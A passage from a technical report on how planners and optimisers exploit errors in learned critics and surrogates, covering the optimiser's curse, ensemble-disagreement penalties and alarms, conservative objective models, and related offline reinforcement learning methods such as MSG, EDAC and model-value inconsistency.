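When engineers have examples of failures, they can use those to set the alarm's threshold instead, as the bottle-carrying controller's designers did with recorded spills. With 19 failures, setting the threshold at the lowest score among them limits the chance of missing a similar failure to 1 in 20. With fewer than 19, this method can't guarantee that limit unless the alarm is always on. If one of the 19 resembles plan C, with a spread of only 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.2 and the alarm also goes off for plan A.

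*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests each possible threshold against a limit on false alarms and another on missed failures. If no threshold meets both limits, the method sets none. It would set none for plans like these three unless the engineers tolerated many false alarms or many missed failures.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require more than one warning sign. In *VLA Handover* (2026), a small model on board a robot hands control to a larger model on a server only if two separate scores are both too high, since either score can rise in new but harmless situations. This reduces unnecessary handovers, but the robot gets no help with a failure that raises only one score.

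All these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons why they may not, such as worn hardware and drifting sensors, and the alarm itself can be another. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) set a threshold that should have been exceeded 10% of the time, but the measured rate on ordinary runs was 15.6%. The rate rose to 33.3% when the controller replanned more often in response to high uncertainty, because it was then checking the most uncertain states more often. A valid guarantee would require recalibrating on the controller's own behaviour, repeatedly if that behaviour keeps changing, or correcting for the difference between the calibration states and the states the controller checks.

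## Why does optimisation find states where the uncertainty is understated?

A planner tends to choose plans whose cost the critic underestimates. Once the planner adds an uncertainty penalty to the predicted cost, it also tends to choose plans whose uncertainty the critic understates.

### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the basic effect the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint, even if every estimate is unbiased. To see this for a critic, suppose that its prediction $V(p)$ is right on average for each plan $p$. Let $\hat p$ be the plan with the lowest prediction and $p^*$ the plan with the lowest true cost $J$. Then

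$$\mathbb{E}[V(\hat p)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[V(p^*)] \;=\; J(p^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[J(\hat p)]$$

The first step holds because $V(\hat p)$ is the lowest prediction, the equality holds because the predictions are unbiased, and the last step holds because no plan costs less than $p^*$. On average, the chosen plan costs at least as much as the critic predicted, and usually more.

Suppose every plan has a true cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The critic gives each prediction an interval of ±1.96, which contains the true cost for 95% of plans. The agent can also stop at a known cost of 8, and does so unless some plan has a lower predicted cost.

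| Plans compared | Average error at the chosen plan | How often the interval contains its true cost | How often the agent acts, though stopping is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 2% |
| 10 | −1.54 | 78% | 21% |
| 100 | −2.51 | 8% | 90% |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The interval misses when the lowest error falls below −1.96. A single error stays above that value with probability 0.975, so the probability that ten errors all do is 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. The average error grows slowly, at a rate close to the $\sqrt{\ln K}$ in Afrin and Shihab's search bounds, but the interval has a fixed width and soon becomes useless. The critic is the same in every row. All the plans in this example cost the same, so it doesn't matter which one the agent picks, and the harm comes from acting at all.

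### The same bias in a critic's training

Reinforcement learning researchers found a version of this problem in the training of critics. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning, in which the critic scores each action in each state and the training target assumes that the agent will take the best-looking action next. With costs instead of rewards, the target is

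$$y = c(s) + \gamma \min_a V(s', a)$$

If $n$ actions are equally good and the critic's errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the lowest error averages $-\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$. With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, this average is −0.2. The target is then too low by 0.2$\gamma$ on average, even though the errors average zero.

Training builds this bias into the critic, and the next target adds more. If this repeats at every step, the divergence $d$ settles where $d = \gamma(d - 0.2)$, which gives −19.8 for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. Thrun and Schwartz analysed a demanding case, with a reward of 1 at a goal 60 steps away and five actions to choose from. They calculated that learning should be expected to fail if the critic's errors could exceed about 0.009.

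They then trained a simulated robot to go around an obstacle to reach a goal. Even with the best method, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One type of network often produced values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no outcome was worth more than 1.

LeCun's simplest training scheme avoids this feedback, but the agent still takes a minimum when it plans. In many current algorithms, a trained policy replaces the explicit minimum, and its updates exploit small errors in the critic in a similar way. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) bounds the resulting bias by a quantity proportional to the critic's variance divided by a temperature. The temperature is lower when the policy exploits the critic more fully. The paper also derives a penalty large enough to cancel the bias, but the derivation assumes the variance is correct.

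### Calibration on average and at the chosen plan

An average can hide a rare but large error, as it did in the earlier test set of 1,600 states, and a wide search can make the agent almost certain to find such an error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a surrogate (a learned stand-in for the true objective) that is exact on good outputs and overrates bad ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, with a true score of −1 and a surrogate score of 1. The root mean square error on ordinary outputs is 0.063. But a search that takes the highest-scoring of 5,000 outputs will pick a bad one 99% of the time, with an error of 2, about 32 times as large.

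*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) treats the general case. If a surrogate overrates a fraction $p$ of candidates by more than some tolerance, the chance that a search over $N$ candidates picks an overrated one can be as high as $1 - (1-p)^N$. If 1% of candidates are overrated and the search covers 100, that chance can reach 63%.

The actual risk depends on whether the errors lie among the candidates with the highest predictions, which a random sample doesn't show. Ma and Zhao used design tasks where they knew every candidate's true result. In one task, they fitted two surrogates in the same way to predict how well a classifier would perform with different settings. The surrogates overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, so they would have looked equivalent in a standard test. When Ma and Zhao used each surrogate to pick from 1,000 candidates, one surrogate's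 pick was never overrated and the other's always was.

They also used conformal prediction to calculate a lower limit for each candidate's true result, which should have failed at most 20% of the time. The limit held for random candidates, but for the selected candidates it failed 99% of the time in the worst of 16 configurations.

Even with unlimited data, an optimiser can find a point where the uncertainty is understated. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) analyses a family of curves that rise steadily and then drop. One such curve rises from 0 to 1 over the first 99% of its range and returns to 0 over the last 1%. The best-fitting straight line through the origin has a root mean square error of only 0.058. An optimiser that maximises the line's prediction picks the far end, where the line predicts 0.995 and the true value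 is 0. If an ensemble of such lines were fitted to unlimited noiseless data, all its members would be identical, so their disagreement at that point would be zero.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data constructed so that no assignment could beat a random one. They followed a standard method, optimising the assignment against a predictive model and then evaluating the result with predictions, and found apparent employment gains of about 60%. These false gains remained large and stable under bootstrap resampling. Studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22–75% using similar methods. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false, and one of the teams has since produced estimates that don't depend on a model.

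### A penalty makes the uncertainty estimate a target

In the earlier choice among three plans, the penalised agent picked plan C because that plan's reported spread was far too small. A search over many plans tends to find such cases, even if the reported spreads are right on average.

In the earlier example, the 1,000 plans each have a true cost of 10 and standard normal errors, so the true spread of the errors is 1 for every plan. If the critic reports a spread of 0.2 for a random half of the plans and 1.8 for the other half, its reports are right on average but uninformative about individual plans. A penalty with a multiplier of 2 then adds 0.4 to the estimated cost of each plan with an understated spread and 3.6 to the estimated cost of each of the others.

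The lowest of 500 standard normal errors averages −3.04. The best penalised score is therefore about 10 − 3.04 + 0.4 = 7.36 among the understated plans and 10.56 among the overstated ones. The search chooses an overstated plan less than once in 100,000 runs. The chosen plan's error averages −3.04, about fifteen times its reported spread of 0.2.

Without the penalty, the average error would have been −3.24, only slightly worse. But half the time the chosen plan would have had a reported spread of 1.8, and an alarm set to go off above 1 would have caught those cases. With the penalty, the same alarm almost never goes off, because the search discards the plans that would trigger it. A penalty and an alarm based on the same uncertainty estimate are therefore not independent safeguards.

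The misreported spreads also make the agent act when it should stop. If the critic correctly reported a spread of 1 for every plan, the penalty would add 2 to every score, and the agent would wrongly act in only 3% of searches. With the random reports, it wrongly acts in 98%.

### Gradient search constructs its own inputs

In these examples, the agent chooses from a fixed list of plans. A gradient-based planner, such as the one in LeCun's design, builds its own plan, so it can reach errors that random sampling would almost never find.

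Suppose a plan consists of $d$ adjustable numbers and that, near the starting plan, the true cost is flat and the critic's error changes linearly with gradient $g$. The change in error from a step of length $r$ in a random direction has a standard deviation of $r\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to $g$. A gradient descent step of the same length lowers the error by $r\lVert g\rVert$, or $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations. With 60 adjustable numbers, that is 7.7 standard deviations, while the best of 1,000 random steps lowers it by only about 3.

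A penalty on ensemble disagreement deters the planner only from moves that increase the disagreement. Close to the starting plan, each of $M$ critics is roughly linear, and their deviations from the mean add up to zero, so those deviations can vary along at most $M-1$ independent directions. With five critics, that is at most four directions. In a space of 60 dimensions, this leaves at least 56 independent directions in which, under this approximation, the planner can move without changing the disagreement.

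If the slope of the mean critic's error is equally likely to point in any direction, a planner that moves only in those 56 directions still gets about $\sqrt{56/60}$, or 97%, of the false reduction in cost that it could get using all 60. This applies only to small moves, because farther away the critics curve in different ways and their disagreement may rise. If the critics' errors have the same slope, adding more critics wouldn't help even for small moves.

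A gradient planner needs the critic's gradients to be right as well as its values. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) builds on a bound in which the quality of the final design depends on the gap between the learned gradient and the true one. Errors also accumulate, because each step based on a wrong gradient can take the search farther from the data, where the next gradient is less reliable.

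### Design optimisation against learned surrogates

Engineers face this problem in offline design optimisation, where they look for a better protein, material or robot using only past measurements. They train a network to predict a design's score, then adjust the design to raise the prediction. Higher scores are better here, so the dangerous errors are overestimates. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) points out that an ordinary network outputs no uncertainty, so gradient ascent can exploit its overestimates "without warning".

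*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on seven tasks. Two of the ensemble methods used gradient ascent, one on the mean prediction and the other on the lowest prediction of any member (the worst-member rule for scores). Each method proposed 128 designs. The figures below show the true score of each method's best design, averaged over eight trials, for the four tasks with continuous designs.

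| Task | Best design in the data | One network | Ensemble mean | Ensemble minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.479 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.889 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 1.391 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.506 |

The ant-like robot is the clearest case of exploitation. Gradient ascent on one network produced designs whose best true score was about half that of a design already in the data. The ensembles recovered much of the loss, but their best designs still scored below the best one in the data. Scoring each method by the best of 128 designs is also generous, because a planner carries out only one plan.

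The normalised average over all seven tasks was 0.750 for one network, 0.852 for the ensemble mean and 0.829 for the ensemble minimum. Using several networks clearly helped, but taking the minimum to be cautious where they disagreed did not improve on averaging them. The difference between the two ensembles may be due to chance, because the results for the hopping robot varied so much between trials.

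The superconductor results, where one network did best of the three, are harder to interpret because the benchmark scores those designs with another learned model instead of a physical test. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, warn that optimisers may be able to exploit such a scorer too.

Trabucco and colleagues' own method doesn't estimate uncertainty. During training, it runs gradient ascent against the current network to find designs $\mu$ that the network may be overrating. It then lowers the predictions there and raises them on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, by minimising

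$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat f(x)]\right)$$

where $\hat f$ is the network and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. This raised the normalised average to 0.985, and it was the only method to beat the best design in the data on every task. Under several assumptions, they prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the predictions at the designs the optimiser finds are no higher than the true scores on average. The proof covers only searches as long as those used in training, so they use 50 steps in both.

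The result suggests that training against the optimiser works better than relying on disagreement to show where it has gone wrong. But the method lowers the predictions for good new designs along with bad ones, and if $\alpha$ is too large, the search can't leave the data at all.

Kim and colleagues reviewed the field four years later and judged that methods based on dropout and deep ensembles "still fall short" of a robust solution. They consider good uncertainty estimates especially important in offline work, where no new data can be collected to correct the errors that the search exploits. They also complain that benchmarks usually measure only the quality of the final designs. A good result could come from a better surrogate, a better search or luck, so these benchmarks give only indirect evidence about the uncertainty estimates.

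### When the effect is mild

The examples with equally good plans are close to a worst case. If the plans differ greatly in true cost, the critic's errors rarely affect which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, with errors of standard deviation 1. The average disappointment was 0.85 when the options were equally good, 0.54 when their true values were 1 apart, 0.21 when they were 2 apart, and 0.07 when they were 3 apart. These figures come from their 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of 1, so the disappointment falls considerably more slowly than they first reported.

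*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula under the assumption of normal distributions. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the predictions, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_N$ the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. Leaving aside any error common to all the options, the prediction for the winner is too favourable by

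$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

If the true costs of 100 plans have a standard deviation of 3 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, then $h^2$ is 0.9. The critic then underestimates the cost of the plan it ranks best by 0.79 on average, compared with 2.51 when all the plans have the same true cost. Thrun and Schwartz expected a similar contrast between games, which often have only a few good moves, and navigation, where many actions are about equally good. A planner that refines its plan may lose the protection that a wide spread of true costs provides, because the plans it compares late in the search tend to have similar costs.

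Comparing fewer plans also helps, but even a single plan can involve selection if the agent accepts or rejects it. Suppose the plan costs 1 more than stopping, and the critic's error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent goes ahead only when the critic underestimates the plan's cost by more than 1, so the error averages −1.53 in the cases where the agent goes ahead.

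A penalty can work well if the uncertainty truly varies, the critic ranks it correctly, and the multiplier is large enough for the number of plans. The table compares the random reports from the earlier example with correct ones, again for 1,000 plans of equal cost.

| True spread | Reported spread | Multiplier | Reported spread of the chosen plan | Its average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every plan | 0.2 or 1.8 at random | 2 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
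| 1 for every plan | 0.2 or 1.8 at random | 4 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| 0.2 for half, 1.8 for half | Correct | 2 | 1.8 | −5.5 |
| 0.2 for half, 1.8 for half | Correct | 4 | 0.2 in 98% of searches | −0.8 |

Even when the reported spreads are correct, a multiplier of 2 is too small. The lowest of 500 errors is about three standard deviations below zero, so a penalty of two standard deviations doesn't cancel it, and the optimiser picks a very uncertain plan. An alarm would still catch that plan because its reported spread is high. A multiplier of 4 solves most of the problem, and Xiao and colleagues' formula for random noise would give about 4.5 for 1,000 options. Raising the multiplier has no effect when the reported spreads are random.

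Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the predictions themselves with Bayesian methods. If the designers know the average cost $m$ of the plans, and costs and errors are normally distributed, the corrected prediction is $m + h^2(V - m)$. In the example with equal costs, $h^2$ is 0, so the corrected prediction is 10 for every plan and the agent stops.

The correction gives the critic a more useful kind of calibration, in which plans predicted to cost 7 do cost 7 on average. The original critic lacked this, since its plans cost 10 whatever it predicted. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) show that a decision-maker with such a predictor can correctly forecast the average result of acting on its predictions. The notes add that the predictor may still be completely uninformative, as the corrected critic is here.

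This kind of calibration is also hard to check where the planner needs it. The usual test groups predictions into bins and compares each bin's average with the outcomes. Wide bins hide local errors, but narrowing them leaves too few cases in each, especially for the lowest predictions, which are rare in any ordinary test set.

Selection can even avoid errors. Some of Ma and Zhao's surrogates, such as random forests, overrated up to 33% of random candidates, yet the chance of selecting an overrated one fell to zero as the number of candidates grew. These models average known results, which probably keeps them from scoring an unfamiliar candidate above everything in the data. Linear models can extrapolate without limit, and on the largest task, with 15,625 neural network designs, using them to select from 1,000 candidates always yielded an overrated one.

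Fresh data from the selected states help because their noise is independent of the noise that led to the selection. Ma and Zhao repeatedly used a surrogate to select from a new pool of candidates and measured only those selected. With 120 measurements, their lower limit on the true result failed at most 15% of the time in all 16 configurations. The conformal limit had failed up to 99% of the time in these configurations. The check applies only to that surrogate and that kind of candidate, so engineers have to repeat it after retraining.

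The data have to be real outcomes, because Bastani and colleagues show that a second model trained on separate data can repeat the first one's bias. Engineers also shouldn't train only on the states the optimiser selects. In one of Ma and Zhao's simulations, labelling the candidates with the highest predictions took 1,800 labels to reach a reliability target that uniform sampling reached with 600. In another, the same strategy sometimes kept collecting data around a misleading peak and left the region with the best candidates unexplored.

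## Does disagreement track critic error in control tasks?

In a simulator, researchers can measure a critic's divergence from the true cost directly. They place the simulated robot in a chosen state, run its policy many times, average the discounted costs and compare the average with the critic's prediction. If the errors are larger where the critics in an ensemble disagree more, disagreement is a useful warning. Most studies of critic ensembles instead report the return, the total reward the trained agent collects, which can improve even if disagreement doesn't track error.

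### Shared and independent targets

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a flaw in how many algorithms train their ensembles. These algorithms combine all the critics' predictions for the next state into one cautious number, such as the most pessimistic prediction, and train every critic on this shared target. The less common choice was to use independent targets, where each critic's bootstrapped target contains its own prediction.

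Suppose the robot's policy is to take the ramp, for which the four critics predict costs of 0, 0, 1 and 1. With independent targets, the critics learn costs of 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 for the yard, so they still disagree while the robot is there and can turn back. With a shared worst-member target, all four learn 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. Their prediction is still somewhat cautious, but they no longer disagree, so an alarm based on disagreement would not go off until the robot was on the ramp.

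Shared targets can also turn the penalty into a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove this for critics that are linear, or so wide that they behave linearly during training. In terms of costs, let the vector $V_m$ hold critic $m$'s predictions at all the next states in the dataset, and let $c$ hold the recorded costs. A matrix $W$ describes how the network generalises: each entry is the change in the prediction at one next state when the target at one recorded step rises by 1. After fitting its targets $y_m$, a critic predicts

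$$V_m = W y_m + e_m$$

where $e_m$ depends only on the critic's random starting weights and averages zero. Independent targets are $y_m = c + \gamma V_m$. If repeated training settles down, the result is

$$V_m = (I - \gamma W)^{-1}(Wc + e_m)$$

A cautious estimate adds one standard deviation to the mean. The penalty is then the standard deviation of $(I - \gamma W)^{-1} e_m$, which can't be negative.

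With shared targets, the critics differ only by $e_m$. Let $\sigma$ hold the standard deviations of $e_m$, and let $L$ be the cautious estimate, so that every critic's target is $c + \gamma L$. Then

$$L = W(c + \gamma L) + \sigma = (I - \gamma W)^{-1}(Wc + \sigma)$$

The penalty is now $(I - \gamma W)^{-1}\sigma$. Although $\sigma$ is never negative, the penalty can be negative when $W$ has negative entries. Such entries can arise when a straight line is fitted through two points, because raising the right-hand point lowers the line to the left of the left-hand point.

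For example, suppose the critics' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 at state A and 1 at state B. Suppose also that raising the target for the step that leads to B by 1 lowers the prediction at A by 1, and that no other target affects either prediction. With $\gamma$ = ½, the penalty at B raises that target by 0.5, which lowers the prediction at A by 0.5. A's own penalty adds back only 0.2, so the cautious cost of A is 0.3 below the estimate without caution. With independent targets, the two sources of spread, if independent, combine to √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.54, and the penalty is positive.

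To see how easily this happens, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics, random rewards and 25 recorded steps each. After excluding runs in which training could diverge, they found 221 where the shared penalty became a bonus in at least one next state. Each input had 60 random numbers, far more than 25 steps could constrain. The flaw is therefore easy to produce, but the simulations don't show how common it is in real tasks.

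They also tested where the disagreement appears. In a small simulated world, an agent moves along a line towards a reward at the right-hand end. They deleted the data from the middle third of the line and trained 64 critics to evaluate a policy that always moves right. The critics should be fairly certain to the right of the gap and uncertain to the left of it, because every path from the left crosses the gap. The critics showed this pattern when they were trained with independent targets.

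This is good evidence that disagreement can indicate missing data several steps ahead, but the result depended on the type of network. The spread almost vanished in very wide networks of the kind the proof describes, though it remained in ordinary networks and in a different kind of wide network.

### The MSG algorithm

Ghasemipour and colleagues' algorithm, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), trains separate critics with independent targets on a fixed dataset. The policy maximises the critics' mean predicted reward minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiplier was 4 or 8 in most experiments. An optional second term lowers the predicted value of the policy's own actions and raises that of the recorded ones, much as Trabucco and colleagues did for design optimisation.

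The hardest tests were mazes in which an ant-like robot must reach the opposite corner. The data consist of runs along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to combine pieces of different runs. It earns a reward only at the goal. The table gives scores out of 100 and includes Implicit Q-Learning, the best earlier method.

| Maze and dataset | Implicit Q-Learning | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
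| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The agent needed independent critics to solve the mazes. When the researchers changed two lines of code so that the critics shared a cautious target, the agent failed completely, with either 4 or 64 critics. On easier locomotion tasks, four critics with a shared worst-member target did about as well as MSG. With 64 critics, the shared version got much worse on 7 of the 12 datasets, while MSG's results hardly changed.

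Increasing the ensemble from 4 to 64 critics made no noticeable difference to MSG's performance on the locomotion tasks, where the data cover a narrow range of behaviour. On the large mazes, performance rose steadily with the number of critics.

Training 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three kinds of ensemble that need less compute, including one in which the critics share every layer except the last. All three were unreliable on the mazes and failed with most settings. This is discouraging for an agent like LeCun's, whose critics would all depend on one perception module, although the maze critics received a ready-made description of the state, so the layers they shared were not perception layers.

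MSG also had trouble when the dataset contained only expert behaviour, and could then need the second term. The researchers' explanation is that an ensemble can't predict the value of bad actions if it has never seen any. The robot has the same problem with the ramp.

### Why a higher return is not enough

A penalty on critic disagreement can raise the return even when disagreement doesn't show which cost estimates are wrong. Suppose the critics disagree equally about two unfamiliar states that are equally far from the data, but their average estimate is far too low for one state's cost and exactly right for the other's. A large penalty keeps the agent away from both states, and the return improves because the agent avoids the one whose cost is underestimated. A penalty on distance from the data would work just as well.

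The maze results suggest that disagreement adds something beyond staying near the data. CQL, an earlier method, lowers the value of unfamiliar actions without estimating uncertainty, and its published scores on the two large mazes were only 15.8 and 14.9. On the large "play" maze, the best version of MSG with 64 critics didn't use the second term, so disagreement was its only safeguard. But a path made of familiar pieces also stays near the data, and the researchers compared settings by return without testing whether the critics disagreed most where their predictions were most wrong.

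The same reservation applies to QU-SAC, whose propagated penalty improved returns on the hopping robot. Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran a more direct test on a cart-pole task, comparing uncertainty with the actual value error.

### SAC-N, EDAC and learned caution

An and colleagues' SAC-N and EDAC (2021) had already made large critic ensembles popular in offline learning. SAC-N trains $N$ critics on a shared worst-member target. EDAC adds the training term described earlier, which lets it use fewer critics. Both did better than earlier methods on standard locomotion datasets. Ghasemipour and colleagues' results suggest that this success depended partly on the tasks, since their version of the worst-member target failed in the mazes. They didn't test EDAC's extra term in the mazes.

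The worst-member rule can also be far too cautious for an agent that has to gather its own data. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, trained agents on 14 simulated control tasks with ten critics and 20 training updates per step. SAC-N came close to their method on one task, a walking humanoid, but was well behind on the others. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored 1, while their method scored 4,744. This problem doesn't show up in offline learning because the data has already been collected.

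Their method, AEA, learns during training how cautious to be. It adds a multiple of the disagreement to the mean predicted reward, and a negative multiplier makes the target cautious. At each update, AEA checks whether most of the new targets are above or below the current estimates, then adjusts the multiplier to bring the two closer. The multiplier for the critics' targets usually became negative, while the one that guided the policy stayed near zero or became positive. Both varied a lot between tasks, so a multiplier tuned on one robot may not suit another. AEA had the highest average return on 10 of the 14 tasks.

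Adding a multiple of the disagreement to a critic's predicted cost can correct its average error even when the disagreement doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose the critic's mean prediction is 4 too low at one state and correct at another, with a disagreement of 1 at both. Adding twice the disagreement makes the average error zero, but the first prediction is still 2 too low and the second is now 2 too high.

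Werge and colleagues prove that their corrected target is right on average under certain conditions. One is that the average gap between the current estimate and the uncorrected target doesn't depend on the amount of disagreement. So the proof uses disagreement as a convenient quantity to scale, and it would hold even if disagreement gave no information about which targets were biased.

The proof also assumes that the critics' errors are independent, so that a large enough ensemble removes the noise entirely. Werge and colleagues acknowledge that critics trained on the same stored experience violate this assumption, so the error those critics share would remain.

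### Disagreement about values or about next states

Perhaps it would be better to measure critics' disagreement on something other than values. In *Query the Agent*, Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022) gave each of three critics an extra output that predicts the next state from the critic's last hidden layer. To explore, the agent practised reaching the states where the spread of these predictions was largest.

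The agent learned to solve simulated mazes much faster with this signal than with disagreement among value predictions. Alverio and colleagues argue that a value prediction is noisier because it combines errors about the reward, the next state and that state's value. A prediction of the next state contains only one of these errors.

The comparison put value disagreement at some disadvantage because the critics shared a target, the lower of two critics' predictions. As the yard example showed, a shared target removes disagreement about later states. Independent critics might have done better.

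Agreement about the next state also doesn't guarantee a correct value. If the robot has a good model of how it rolls, all its critics could correctly predict that it will reach the bottom of the ramp and still underestimate the cost of being there.

Alverio and colleagues did map value errors for one maze from one training run. The critics' error and the spread of the next-state predictions both tended to be larger far from the starting point. This is encouraging, but the researchers compared the maps by eye and gave no correlation. They also measured error against the value of an optimal policy. By that measure, a critic that correctly predicts a poor policy's failure is wrong, although its divergence, as defined at the start of this report, is zero.

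As a further check, the researchers added small amounts of noise to the uncertainty estimates, and learning collapsed. They concluded that the method depends on highly precise estimates. A simpler explanation is the rule for choosing goals, which rescaled uncertainty to run from 0 to 1 and selected only from states above about 0.94. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest amount they tried, would change which states passed that threshold even if the original estimates had little to do with the critic's error.

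### One critic at several horizons

An agent with a world model can also look for disagreement within a single critic. It can ask the critic for a state's value directly, or simulate one step and apply the critic there, or simulate two steps, and so on. If the model and the critic are both right, all the answers agree. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the standard deviation of these answers as a measure of uncertainty. In cost terms, the estimate after $k$ simulated steps is

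$$V^{(k)}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(s_0) + \gamma c(s_1) + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} c(s_{k-1}) + \gamma^k V(s_k)\right]$$

with $V^{(0)} = V$. The expectation is over the model's predictions.

On the ramp, the robot's critic outputs 0. If the model correctly predicts that the ramp leads to the ditch, simulating one step gives 0 + ½ × 8 = 4. The two estimates have a standard deviation of 2, and the alarm goes off even though there is only one critic. Four critics that all output 0 would have shown no disagreement.

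The method misses the critic's error when the model and the critic are wrong in compatible ways. If the model predicts that the ramp leads to level ground where coasting is free, and the critic assigns that ground a cost of 0, every estimate is 0 even though the true cost is 4. The method can also raise a false alarm, because a bad model can disagree with a perfect critic.

Some agents are more likely than others to have compatible mistakes. Dreamer, one of three kinds that Filos and colleagues tested, trains its value function entirely on simulated runs to make it consistent with the model. That consistency comes partly from the training, so it doesn't mean that the value is right. LeCun's critic could also learn from imagined states, which would bring the same risk.

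The experiments compared familiar states with unfamiliar ones. In a grid of 25 cells, the researchers removed one corner from the training data, and the estimates were least consistent around that corner. With 20 simulated steps, the pattern resembled that of an ordinary ensemble. The researchers also trained agents on five video games with many levels. Inconsistency was low on the training levels and higher on new ones. As the agents trained on more levels, their inconsistency on new levels fell and their scores there improved.

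This last result comes close to what a safety alarm requires, since the critic probably makes more mistakes on unfamiliar levels. But it compares averages over whole groups of levels, and an alarm has to pick out the states within a level where the critic is wrong. Filos and colleagues didn't compare the signal with measured value errors at individual states.

Seeking inconsistency helped with exploration. In a walking task that gave no reward until the agent walked fairly well, it raised Dreamer's score from 570 to 1,000, the highest possible. An ensemble of five value functions reached 980. In the small grid, avoiding inconsistency helped the agent stay out of the unfamiliar corner after the researchers made its movements more random.

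### Noise that two critics share

*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit than earlier work about what disagreement misses. It compares several possible next actions when building a critic's target. Two critics rank the actions by the mean of their predictions minus a multiple of their disagreement, and a third critic checks the value of the chosen action.

In one of their tests, the true value of an action $a$ between −1 and 1 is $1 - a^2$, so the best action is 0, with a value of 1. Both critics overestimate actions near 0.55, one by up to 0.45 and the other by up to 0.225. The true value at 0.55 is about 0.70, but the critics' mean is about 1.035, so 0.55 scores higher than the best action. Subtracting the critics' disagreement of 0.225 lowers that score to 0.81, and the best action again scores highest. In the simulations, which also included random noise, subtracting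 the disagreement led to much better choices of action than using the first critic alone.

The penalty worked because one critic's error was larger than the other's. If both had overrated the action by 0.45, their mean would have been about 1.15, and the penalty would have had no effect because they would not have disagreed.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add a fixed minimum to the uncertainty, which was 0.05 in the experiments. They checked it on separate simulated data with controlled noise, including noise that affected both critics at once. The minimum makes the algorithm slower to discard an action when the critics happen to agree, but because it is the same for every action, it can't show which actions both critics overrate.

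The third critic kept the estimated values almost unbiased in this test, mainly because Zou and colleagues had placed its errors elsewhere, near −0.55. In the full algorithm, all three critics learn from the same target and stored experience, so nothing ensures that the third will be right where the other two are wrong.

CARE-VI had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of three base algorithms and four robot tasks, with three runs of each. Replacing the disagreement-based screening with a simpler ranking lowered returns by 4.4% on average. The screening therefore seems useful, but only the tests with known values show it handling errors, and the researchers designed those errors themselves.

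### Critics that predict safety costs

Two other studies from 2026 use ensembles to predict a safety cost, which brings them closer to the robot's situation. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) gives an agent a cost budget for each episode. Before each action, a shield compares the highest future cost that any critic predicts with the remaining budget, and reduces the probability of actions that would exceed it.

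If 5 units of budget remain and two equally likely actions have predicted costs of 4 and 7, the second gets a weight of $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, relative to the first, so the agent still chooses it about 12% of the time. Kwon and colleagues prefer this soft rule because a hard limit is sensitive to errors in the critics.

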